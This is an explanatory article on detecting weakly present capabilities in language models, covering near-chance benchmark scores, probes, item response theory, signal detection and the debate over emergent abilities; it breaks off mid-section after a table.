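# Finding the mechanisms of capabilities that are only weakly present in a model

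## What a near-chance score can hide

Developers find out much of what a large language model can do only by testing it after training. Safety evaluators test whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. A model that fails a task can still contain part of the mechanism for it, and a later version may need only the missing part, so a low score is less reassuring than most people assume. Researchers look for these partial mechanisms by sampling a model's answers many thousands of times, training it a little further, reading its internal state, or comparing copies saved at different points in its training. It is not yet clear whether any of these methods can give reliable warning of a dangerous capability before it shows in the model's behaviour.

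If a model scores 26% on 1,000 four-option questions about a hazardous procedure, it has answered ten more correctly than the 250 expected from guessing. Guessing alone would quite often produce a score at least that high.

Evaluators do rely on such tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), for example, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Its team withheld 122 sensitive biosecurity questions and found that two models scored about as well on them as on the published ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions, so a model that knows no biology could score well above the 25% expected by chance. It is harder to spot the opposite error, where a model has some of the relevant machinery but still scores 25%. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,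 points out, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly to make that continuation more likely. Each such shift is a training step. Nobody writes facts or procedures into the weights by hand. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and running the same test on a series of checkpoints shows how an ability developed.

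A model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Each prompt passes through a stack of layers (28 and 36 in two of the small models discussed below). For every token (a word or word fragment), each layer takes in a list of numbers and adds something to it. These numbers, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while other units transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token and uses those scores to write its answer.

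Behavioural tests give a model inputs and grade its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a model produces its behaviour by reading or altering the computation between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need internal study, because behavioural tests "can only confirm presence". They also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, which is a serious problem for verifying absence.

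### Five situations behind the same score

The capability may be absent. O'Brien and colleagues created such models by removing documents on hazardous biology from the training text and training networks of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. When the networks rated each answer separately, the most strictly filtered one scored 24.44%, against 36.34% for an otherwise identical network trained on the unfiltered text. It also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. However, it scored 35.37% on a test that displayed all four options at once, perhaps because it had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If the capability is absent, a larger model trained on the same text would probably stay near chance, but one trained on text with more relevant material might not. A forecast of the capability then depends on the plans for the next training run, and studying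 the current model adds little.

A model may have some of the components a capability needs and lack others. The filtered networks are also an example of this. They did well once the evaluators put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so they could read a technical text and match it to an option, but they lacked the facts. In a much smaller case, one missing part is enough to hold a capability back. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, language models learn to predict "B". They do this with two attention heads in successive layers. The first marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses the marks to find what followed the earlier "A". A one-layer network cannot contain this pair. In a 2022 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson and colleagues built the marking step into the architecture, and one-layer networks then learned to use earlier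 text to improve their predictions, which they otherwise never do. If a hazardous capability is missing only some of its components, the next model could improve abruptly (researchers call such a jump emergence, and dispute how much of it is real). Models could also stay at chance for several generations if the missing part is hard to learn.

A model may also compute the answer but fail to give it. *Represented but misread* (2026) distinguishes between encoding the cues in a text and reading that encoding out into an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme failure of the second step. The researchers asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The model answered YES every time and scored exactly 50%, because half the conclusions did follow. The researchers then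 trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations, and tested it on logical structures that were not in its training data. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, the probe ranked the valid one higher about 96% of the time. The model's own scores for YES and NO gave the correct ranking about 89% of the time, but YES always scored well above NO. Shifting the cut-off between YES and NO by one fixed amount raised accuracy to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

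That 96% somewhat overstates the model's logical ability, since a probe without access to the premises still reached 82% using only the plausibility of the conclusions. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 93% without help. If someone had tested only behaviour, the ability would have seemed to appear suddenly between the two sizes.

On a four-option test, a model can also pick the right option but attach the wrong letter to it, which earns no credit. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that two small models settled on an option soon after reading the list and attached a letter to it only later, shortly before answering. Small models often have trouble with the lettered format. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a report on one, SmolLM2, whose score on a general-knowledge exam passed 25% only after 6 trillion tokens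 of training. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, describes the alternative of comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer texts themselves.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding versions of the same tests, borrowing the idea from research on young children. The gap in performance between versions was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training. This is a problem for anyone tracking a capability across models of increasing size, because a demanding test underestimates the smallest models most, and an early warning would have to come from them.

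A near-chance score can also hide rare success. Suppose the model can answer 13 of the 1,000 questions and guesses at the rest. Its expected score is 13 plus a quarter of 987, or about 260. That is 26%, which a model that guesses on every question could also get with a little luck. On open-ended tasks, where guessing earns about zero, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of failing all of 20 attempts. Hu and Frank similarly point out that a model can give the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one and still almost never write it, because both probabilities are low. Rare success is better evidence than any of the internal signs, since all the necessary parts must have worked together at least once. A larger model may only need to do the same thing more often, and a user who can recognise a right answer can already get one from the current model by sampling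 many times.

Finally, a competing mechanism may suppress the right answer. It can be as crude as a preference for one letter. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, chose "A" on almost every question, so its accuracy was nearly perfect where A was correct and near zero elsewhere. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, this gives a score of about 25%, which is chance. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (2023) describes grammar tests on which a model scored 0% in some categories and 100% in others, for an average near the chance level of 50%. A wrong rule had overridden the right one in part of the test, which can't be seen from the average alone.

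Developers also suppress knowledge deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues took the network trained on all the hazardous text and trained it further to scramble its activations on those topics. Its scores fell to levels comparable with those of the filtered networks. Ordinary further training on encyclopedia articles with no hazardous content quickly undid the suppression, but it did not raise the filtered networks' scores. The risk here hardly depends on the next model, because the capability is already in the weights and anyone who can retrain them may bring it back, even by accident.

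These situations overlap. The constant push towards YES in the logic experiment is a simple competing mechanism, and all five situations can occur across the questions of a single test. The differences still matter to a safety evaluator. A developer that plans to publish the weights has a reason to stop if the knowledge is suppressed, but not if it is absent. If the developer plans a model ten times larger, an answer that the present model computes but does not give is a reason to prepare safeguards before training starts. CSET worries that sudden jumps leave no time for this. The remedies also differ. Villuri and colleagues could correct a misplaced cut-off without access to the model's internals. Recovering an answer that never reaches the model's output scores requires that access, and an answer that is nowhere in the model cannot be recovered.

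### Existence, detection and prediction

People who say that a model "already has" some of a capability may mean that it has a precursor, an internal structure or signal that forms before the capability shows in behaviour. They may also mean that a given method detects the precursor, or that detecting it predicts the capability. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

Probe scores can mislead whether they are low or high. *Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether the activations of a model that could choose competently between two actions contained information about what would follow. The original probe did no better than baselines without access to the activations. A later check showed that the way the experiment assigned labels had made the probe insensitive to those labels, so its failure was weak evidence about what the model represented. In another study, Villuri and colleagues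 had models write out conclusions in their own words, and probes seemed to predict which ones were correct. But a baseline using ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, did as well or better, so the probes may have detected only information already available in the text.

Detecting a mechanism is not enough to predict whether a capability will develop. The filtered biology networks could read a technical passage and answer from it. This ability was easy to detect, and an evaluator might reasonably have called it a precursor of answering unaided. But it was a poor predictor, because the networks lacked the facts and long training on hazardous papers did not readily supply them. There are more encouraging cases, in which a mechanism formed during training before performance improved. According to Barez and colleagues, however, nearly all of them are retrospective: researchers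 studied the finished mechanism first and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints. They already knew what to look for and that it would matter, while an evaluator facing a score of 26% knows neither.

### Why the usual methods need a success

Most methods for finding mechanisms start with something the model does well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. The first step is to choose "a task that the model can perform".

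The requirement is built into the measurements. In activation patching, a researcher takes a "clean" prompt that the model handles correctly and a "corrupted" version with a different answer, copies some activations from the clean run into the corrupted one, and checks how far the original answer comes back. Wong and colleagues use a common yardstick for this:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

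Here $\ell$ is the model's score for the clean prompt's answer in each run. A ratio of 1 means the copied activations restored the answer completely, and 0 means they had no effect. If the model cannot do the task, its scores in the clean and corrupted runs are nearly the same, so the denominator is close to zero and a little noise can change the ratio greatly. How serious this is depends on which of the five situations holds. The model that always answered YES still scored valid and invalid conclusions differently, so patching would have had a difference to restore. If a component is missing, there may be no such difference.

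A near-chance score also makes it hard to judge a finished circuit. Researchers commonly accept a circuit if it recovers the model's own performance on the task, but when that performance is 26%, a circuit that does nothing relevant passes the same test. Methods that search for components that raise performance will also miss the ones that suppress it, as Sharkey and colleagues note. Researchers usually find the internal quantities that track a mechanism's growth during training by analyzing the completed mechanism. A new capability has no completed mechanism to analyze unless another model has already learned the task.

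Probes avoid part of this problem. The evaluator supplies the correct answers for training the probe, so the model does not have to get any right. However, a probe only detects information, and a model can contain information about a procedure without having the steps needed to turn that information into an answer.

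## What test theory says about scores near the floor

A model's answers may contain evidence of a weak capability even when its score is near chance, and an evaluator can look for that evidence without examining the model's internals. Psychologists have the same problem with people who score at the bottom of an intelligence test, or who report seeing nothing when a word flashes on a screen. They have worked out what can be learned from such results, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

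### How many questions it takes

A model that guesses on every four-option question will score 25% on average. Its score on a test of $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/n}$, which is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions. About one in four guessing models would score 26% or more on a test of that length.

Now take a model whose true accuracy, meaning its average over an unlimited supply of similar questions, is 27%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knows slightly under 3% of the answers. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect this model four times out of five (80% power), with a test that wrongly flags a pure guesser only one time in twenty (the 5% level). The number of questions required is

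$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} + 0.84\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73}}{0.27-0.25}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}700$$

A guesser's score stays within 1.96 standard errors of 25% in 95% of tests. For a test to detect better-than-chance accuracy 80% of the time, the true accuracy must be another 0.84 standard errors above that range. Detecting a true accuracy of 26% takes about 14,800 questions, and halving the difference from 25% roughly quadruples the number needed.

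Few benchmarks are this long. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 11, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. With that many questions, a model would need a true accuracy of about 34% for the test to tell it apart from guessing four times out of five. MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, has 14,042 questions across 57 subjects, but some subjects have only 100. With 100 questions, the model would need about 38%.

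Lengthening the test does not remove other errors. The formula assumes that each guess succeeds independently with a probability of 25%. A model that always answers "A" or picks the longest option breaks this assumption. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. An evaluator who tests 20 checkpoints that are all guessing has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that scores "significantly" above chance.

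### Scores that pile up at the bottom

More questions help little if all of them are too hard. Zhu and Gonzalez point out in *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* (2017) that two children who both score zero on a vocabulary test may still differ in how many words they know. The test cannot measure this difference, and scores bunch at its lower end, which is called a floor effect.

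Sometimes the scoring creates the floor by giving the same lowest score to people whose answers differ. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem in the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Examiners convert the raw score on each of ten subtests into a standard score, which has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for people of the same age. The lowest possible standard score is 1, three standard deviations below average. The sample was 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, who all had an IQ below 70 and at least one subtest at the floor. On the test of non-verbal reasoning, raw scores anywhere from 0 to 17 could become a standard score of 1. About 58% of the sample received that score, but only 1% had a raw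 score of zero.

Sansone and colleagues obtained the publisher's averages and standard deviations for raw scores and measured each person's distance from the average directly:

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the raw score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for the age group. A ten-year-old with a raw score of 10 on non-verbal reasoning, where the average is 24.31 and the standard deviation is 3.37, is 4.25 standard deviations below average. That is −2.75 on the usual scale, but the score from the examiner's manual would be 1.

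The recovered differences helped explain scores on other tests. The standard score for non-verbal reasoning explained 32% of the variation in a separate reasoning test, and adding the new score raised this to 40%. For a vocabulary test, the figure rose from 45% to 51%. Two participants had a standard score of 1 on all ten subtests and so looked identical, but their new scores showed different strengths and weaknesses.

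Rescoring can only recover differences that the raw scores contain. On the verbal reasoning subtest, 47% of the sample had a raw score of zero, so the formula has no differences to recover among them. Extending the scale downwards is not enough either. The Stanford-Binet has an extended IQ that goes down to 10 instead of 40, but 36% of the sample scored 10.

Floor effects matter most when measuring change. Hamburg, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, reviewed one study in which two thirds of the adults over 35 without dementia were at the floor for verbal IQ, as were 84% of those with dementia. No one in either group was at the floor on raw scores, which averaged about 31 without dementia and 19 with it. IQ scores would therefore have missed much of the decline, just as a benchmark on which a model scores at the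 floor can miss progress from one checkpoint to the next.

A language model's percent correct on a multiple-choice test is already a conversion of its raw output. The model computes a probability for every option, and the usual scoring records only whether the most probable one was right. Some of the differences lost in scoring may therefore still be present in the probabilities. The floor is also harder to recognize on these tests. Scores at the floor of the Stanford-Binet pile up on a single lowest value, but on a four-option test they scatter around 25%, which looks like ordinary variation between models.

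Statisticians can also treat a score at the floor as an upper limit on the true value. In the Tobit model that Zhu and Gonzalez recommend, a latent score $y^*$ follows a straight line plus random error, and the test shows it only above the floor $l$:

$$y^* = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + e, \qquad y = \max(y^*, l)$$

In their simulations, methods that ignored the floor gave biased estimates and misleading significance tests. Anyone who plots accuracy against model size risks the same error if they treat the smallest models' 25% as a measurement of their ability. The real trend may rise throughout, with only its upper part visible. However, the Tobit model assumes that the line continues below the floor, which is the very point in dispute for a capability that seems to appear suddenly.

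### How guessing destroys information

Item response theory puts the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers on one scale. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied its three-parameter version to the results of more than 3,000 language models. A model of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

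The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which this probability is halfway between $c$ and 1. The discrimination $a$ controls how steeply it rises there. The guessing parameter $c$ is the probability that even the weakest model succeeds. Researchers estimate it from the data, so it can exceed 25% on a question with an obvious giveaway.

Some questions reveal more about $\theta$ than others. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is the squared slope of $P$ divided by the variance of the right-or-wrong result. With $Q = 1-P$, the three-parameter curve gives

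$$I = a^2\,\frac{Q}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

Zhou and colleagues use a more general formula, with a fourth parameter to account for questions that even the best models sometimes get wrong. When that parameter equals 1, their formula reduces to this one. The total information is the sum of the information from each question, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information.

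Suppose $a = 1$ and the model's ability is three units below the question's difficulty. Li and colleagues put near-random models at about −3 on a scale centred on zero, so this roughly describes such a model on a question of middling difficulty. If guessing never works ($c = 0$), the model succeeds 4.7% of the time and each question provides about 0.045 units of information. If guessing works a quarter of the time ($c = 0.25$), the model succeeds 28.6% of the time, but each question provides only about 0.006 units. To estimate the model's ability with a standard error of 0.5, an evaluator would need about 90 questions without guessing and about 710 with it.

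Guessing reduces the information in two ways. It flattens the curve, because ability can now raise the chance of a right answer only from 25% to 100%. It also makes the results noisier, because about five in six of this model's right answers are luck. The loss is greater for weaker models, and for one five units below the difficulty, guessing cuts the information about fiftyfold.

| Ability minus difficulty | Information, no guessing | Information, $c = 0.25$ | Questions for a standard error of 0.5, $c = 0.25$ |
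|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 27 |
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.006 | about 710 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.0001 | about 31,000 |

In this theory, the most precise estimate of ability weights each right answer by $a$ times the share of such answers that come from ability rather than guessing. With $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, this weight is 0.8 for a question that matches the model's ability and 0.17 for one three units too hard. Two models that both score 27% can therefore receive different ability estimates if one was right mostly on the easier questions and the other's right answers were scattered at random. When Li and colleagues ranked models by estimated ability instead of accuracy, between 23% and 31% of them moved by more than ten places.

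This approach is limited at the very lowest scores. Li and colleagues had to exclude the weakest 0.1% of models when fitting the curves because including them made the estimates unstable. Those models might be the most interesting to someone looking for the first traces of an ability.

### Asking easier questions

Given the table, a natural remedy is to ask questions closer to the model's level. In adaptive testing, a program updates its estimate of the test taker's ability after each answer, then picks the question that is most informative at that ability. Weaker models therefore get easier questions.

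Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on checkpoints from the training of six language models. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the results of 102 other models. They then measured how well a short test predicted a checkpoint's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. With ten random questions scored by accuracy, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring ten random questions by item response theory reduced the error to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1. Their index of how much the score jumped between successive checkpoints fell from 29.0 to 10.7. With 500 questions, adaptive testing improved the rank prediction by less than one place.

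These averages cover whole training runs, so they do not show how much of the gain came from models near the floor. Hofmann and colleagues also used a two-parameter curve, which does not account for guessing. On four-option questions, this curve overstates how informative the test is and leads the program to choose questions that are slightly too hard. With $a = 1$ and $c = 0.25$, the most informative question is about 0.3 units easier than the model's ability.

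A more basic difficulty with dangerous capabilities is that results on easy questions can predict results on hard ones only if both depend on the same ability. If the easy questions had their answers in the prompt, an evaluator would credit O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology networks with hazardous knowledge when they could only read the answers. The scale also needs calibration models that succeed on the hard questions. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the method effectively assigns the maximum difficulty to every question that no calibration model answers correctly. Adaptive testing can therefore show how far a weak model is from an ability that stronger models already have, but not how far it is from one that no model has yet.

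### Using the answer probabilities

Two models that both get a question wrong receive the same accuracy score, even if one gave the right answer a probability of 40% and the other 2%. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a fractional-response model, which takes the probability of the right answer as the score and fits the item response curve to it. The method can also combine these scores with right-or-wrong results from models whose developers do not reveal probabilities.

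In their simulations, using probabilities alone gave the most precise estimates of both ability and difficulty. Adding 50 simulated models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong results improved the estimates for the questions slightly more than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong results. Part of this advantage was built in, since the simulation gave probabilities less random variation than single answers. Probabilities from real models generally vary less too, because they do not depend on the luck of one guess, but we cannot learn from the simulation how much less.

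Results on real data from MMLU are less favourable, because probabilities recovered the least information in the subjects where the models were weakest. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from 6,544 models and had probabilities for nearly all of them. In abstract algebra, one of the hardest subjects, 46 of the 100 questions had a slope of zero, which means that better models did not give the right answer a higher probability. The same was true of 121 of 270 questions in high-school mathematics, but only 5 of 193 in high-school government and politics. The fitted curve again has no guessing term, so the method gives partial credit to a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options and gets 0.25 on every question.

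Scores from the two methods are also hard to compare. For 22 models with both kinds of result, right-or-wrong scoring tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers took the most probable option as the model's answer and marked it right or wrong. An evaluator who switched methods between models could mistake the gap for progress.

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) use answer probabilities to forecast how larger models will perform. They fitted item response curves to 6,612 checkpoints and found that estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Extending the line predicts a larger model's ability, and each question's curve converts that ability into a predicted chance of success. After the initial calibration, their method estimated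 these trends more reliably with 50 questions per benchmark than traditional methods did.

This is close to what an early-warning system would need, because a question that every small model fails can still have a predicted rise. Such a forecast rests on the position of the question on the difficulty scale. For a question that no calibrating model answers with more than chance probability, that position is largely guesswork. (How far such continuous measures make sudden gains disappear is a dispute of its own.)

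### Ability and reluctance

On a yes/no test, a model can also score near chance because it rarely answers yes. Suppose a model checks programs for a security flaw that half of them contain. It reports the flaw in 2% of the flawed programs (hits) and 0.1% of the sound ones (false alarms). Its accuracy is the average of 2% and 99.9%, or about 51%.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell the two kinds of program apart from the willingness to say yes. It assumes that each program produces some amount of evidence for a flaw. For sound programs the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For flawed programs the distribution has the same shape, but its mean is higher by $d'$, the sensitivity. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold $t$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, the hit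 rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$ are

$$H = \Phi(d' - t), \qquad F = \Phi(-t)$$

Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ gives $z(H) = d' - t$ and $z(F) = -t$. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two distributions:

$$\lambda = t - \frac{d'}{2} = -\frac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

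A positive criterion means the model is biased against saying yes. In the example, $z(0.02)$ is −2.05 and $z(0.001)$ is −3.09, so $d'$ is about 1.04 and the criterion is about 2.57. An unbiased observer with the same sensitivity would put the threshold at the midpoint and score $\Phi(d'/2)$, or about 70%. According to the theory, a model that appears to be guessing has substantial ability and a strong bias against saying yes.

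Counting hits and false alarms separately can reveal this without the theory. With 1,000 programs of each kind, the model would typically get 1,019 of 2,000 right, which is well within the range expected from guessing. But it would say yes 21 times, and 20 of those answers would be correct. If its answers had nothing to do with the flaw, a result this lopsided would happen about once in 100,000 tests.

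The size of $d'$ is much less certain. It depends heavily on a single false alarm, and two more would reduce the estimate from 1.04 to about 0.7. With only 100 programs of each kind, the evaluator would expect two hits and probably no false alarms, and a false alarm rate of zero is a problem because $z(0)$ is infinite. Researchers make small corrections to the counts in such cases, but at this sample size the correction largely determines the estimate.

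The theory's prediction was accurate for the small model that answered YES to every logic question. The model's scores ranked 89% of pairs correctly. Assuming normal distributions with equal spread, that corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.73 and an unbiased accuracy of 81%, which is the accuracy Villuri and colleagues found when they moved the cut-off.

### Signal detection in language models

Several studies from 2026 measure sensitivity and criterion in language models directly. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models know when to act, for example by calling an external tool. On one existing benchmark, two small models were about equally good at telling when the tool was needed, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But one rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most questions, including many where it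 shouldn't have.

Ordinary yes/no benchmarks have no common zero point for the criterion, because each estimate depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote questions for which a rule computes the strength of the evidence. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so the right answer changes while the knowledge needed stays the same. They fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes at each level of evidence. They took the curve's slope as the sensitivity and the level of evidence where it crosses 50% as the criterion.

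Across 44 models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, while the criterion varied less predictably. Two releases of one 24-billion-parameter model had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Most models were biased against answering yes, and in a few this was largely a preference for the word "No". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, those models no longer seemed especially cautious. Twelve models had very low sensitivity, and their rates of answering yes covered almost the whole possible range. Their poor scores did reflect an inability to tell the cases apart.

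The researchers could also move the criterion by adding a fixed pattern to a model's activations, or by training the model to imitate a copy of itself altered in this way. The training did not significantly change sensitivity. This is a concern for safety evaluators because if a model fails a test mainly due to a strict criterion, a developer could greatly loosen that criterion in the next release without improving the underlying ability, and users would see what looks like a new capability.

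However, the theory's assumptions do not always hold for language models. Dong and colleagues found that models responded to whether an action helped, but hardly to how much, so the models' answers followed a step instead of the smooth curve the theory assumes. In 9 of the 21 models with a reasonably well-measured criterion, the rate of saying yes never reached 50% at any level of evidence, so the criterion came from extending the curve beyond the data.

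People in a detection experiment say yes more often if they are paid more for hits, but their sensitivity stays the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, works in a similar way. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

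Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also raised measured sensitivity in every condition and made the models answer fewer questions correctly. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest. Sensitivity rose even though the models had learned nothing, because a higher temperature spread out the log-probabilities and made correct and incorrect answers easier to separate. The stimulus here was the model's own answer, which changed with the temperature, whereas in a human experiment the stimulus stays the same when the criterion moves. Telling a model to be cautious didn't change the criterion alone either, since the model refused some questions and its sensitivity fell.

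Cacioli also found that log-probabilities varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The ratio of the smaller spread to the larger is about 0.8 in studies of human memory and was between about 0.5 and 0.85 in these models. This ratio matters for the security example because its model answers yes only in the extreme tail of the evidence, where the wider distribution always has more probability. If the ratio is 0.8, the same 2% of hits and 0.1% of false alarms imply a balanced accuracy of about 59%, instead of the 70% implied by equal spreads. If it is 0.6, they imply 45%, which is worse than guessing. Cacioli measured a different task, so these ratios may not apply to yes/no tests of hazardous skills. But any estimate of hidden ability from a few rare hits depends on the shape of the distributions, which can't be determined from those hits. To check it, an evaluator needs the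 model's scores for yes and no across the whole range, or a way to make the model answer yes more often without changing anything else.

### Two errors from research on unconscious perception

Psychologists have long debated claims that people know more than they can report. In a typical experiment, a word or digit appears for a few hundredths of a second before a pattern covers it. When participants are asked which of two categories it belonged to, they do little better than guessing. Yet the hidden item affects how fast they respond to the next one, or changes their brain activity, so researchers conclude that the brain processed it unconsciously. People who find information inside a model that fails a test reason similarly, and two criticisms of the psychological research also apply to their reasoning.

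David Shanks, in *Regressive research* (2017), criticised studies that select participants, trials or items with chance-level awareness after collecting the data. Any score is partly luck, so a group chosen for low scores includes some who were unlucky. The group's average will rise on a second test, an effect called regression to the mean, so the selected participants may have been aware all along.

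Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 tests of 100 four-option questions each, and its true accuracy is 30% on all of them. It will score 25% or less on about eight of the tests. If the evaluator studies the model's activations on those eight and finds information about the right answers, they may wrongly conclude that the model never uses this information when it answers. The model would probably score about 30% on a fresh set of questions, so it does use at least some of it. The evaluator can avoid this error by using half of the questions to choose the tests and the other half to measure performance.

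The other criticism is of the comparison itself. In *Advancing research on unconscious priming* (2022), Sascha Meyen and colleagues object to inferring that an indirect measure contains more information than direct answers because its average effect is statistically significant while the direct answers are near chance. Significance depends on the number of trials as well as the strength of the signal. Suppose some internal quantity in a model is higher for true statements than for false ones by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 5,000 statements of each kind, the difference is five standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence that it exists. But anyone who used this quantity to judge single statements would be right only 52% of the time. If the model's answers also have a true accuracy of 52%, its score on 1,000 questions will usually not differ significantly from 50%. An evaluator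 could then report highly significant internal information and chance-level behaviour, although the two are equally good at telling true from false.

Meyen and colleagues recommend converting both measures to the same scale, such as $d'$ or accuracy on single trials, and testing the difference between them. Doing this for 15 influential studies of unconscious processing changed the interpretation of many of them. The same rule applies to probes. In the logic experiment, the fair comparison for the probe's 96% is the 89% from the model's own scores, not the 50% accuracy of its answers.

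## Whether sudden gains are real or produced by the metric

In a series of increasingly large models, a score can stay at chance for several models and then rise steeply. If the ability was already growing and the metric hid it, evaluators could have predicted the rise by scoring the same answers differently. If something inside the models changed abruptly, evaluators would have to examine the models' internals, and they might find nothing until shortly before the change. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which explanation is right.

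### The original claim

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper contrasts such abilities with loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. Average loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and developers can extend the curve to predict a larger model's loss.

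Accuracy on many tasks did not improve smoothly as models grew. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The largest GPT-3 also scored at chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. But PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored well above chance without the changes they had proposed.

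A sudden gain on these plots can span a large increase in training compute. On MMLU, the models that did no better than guessing had used about 10²² training operations, and the ones that succeeded had used 30 to 50 times as many. A gradual rise would look like a jump if no one had trained a model in between. The size at which an ability appears also varies between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as large did not.

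Wei and colleagues also reported evidence for the opposing view. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose accuracy was flat, a pattern BIG-Bench's creators had already found. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete because it didn't predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't need to get a long answer entirely right.

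### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

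| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |

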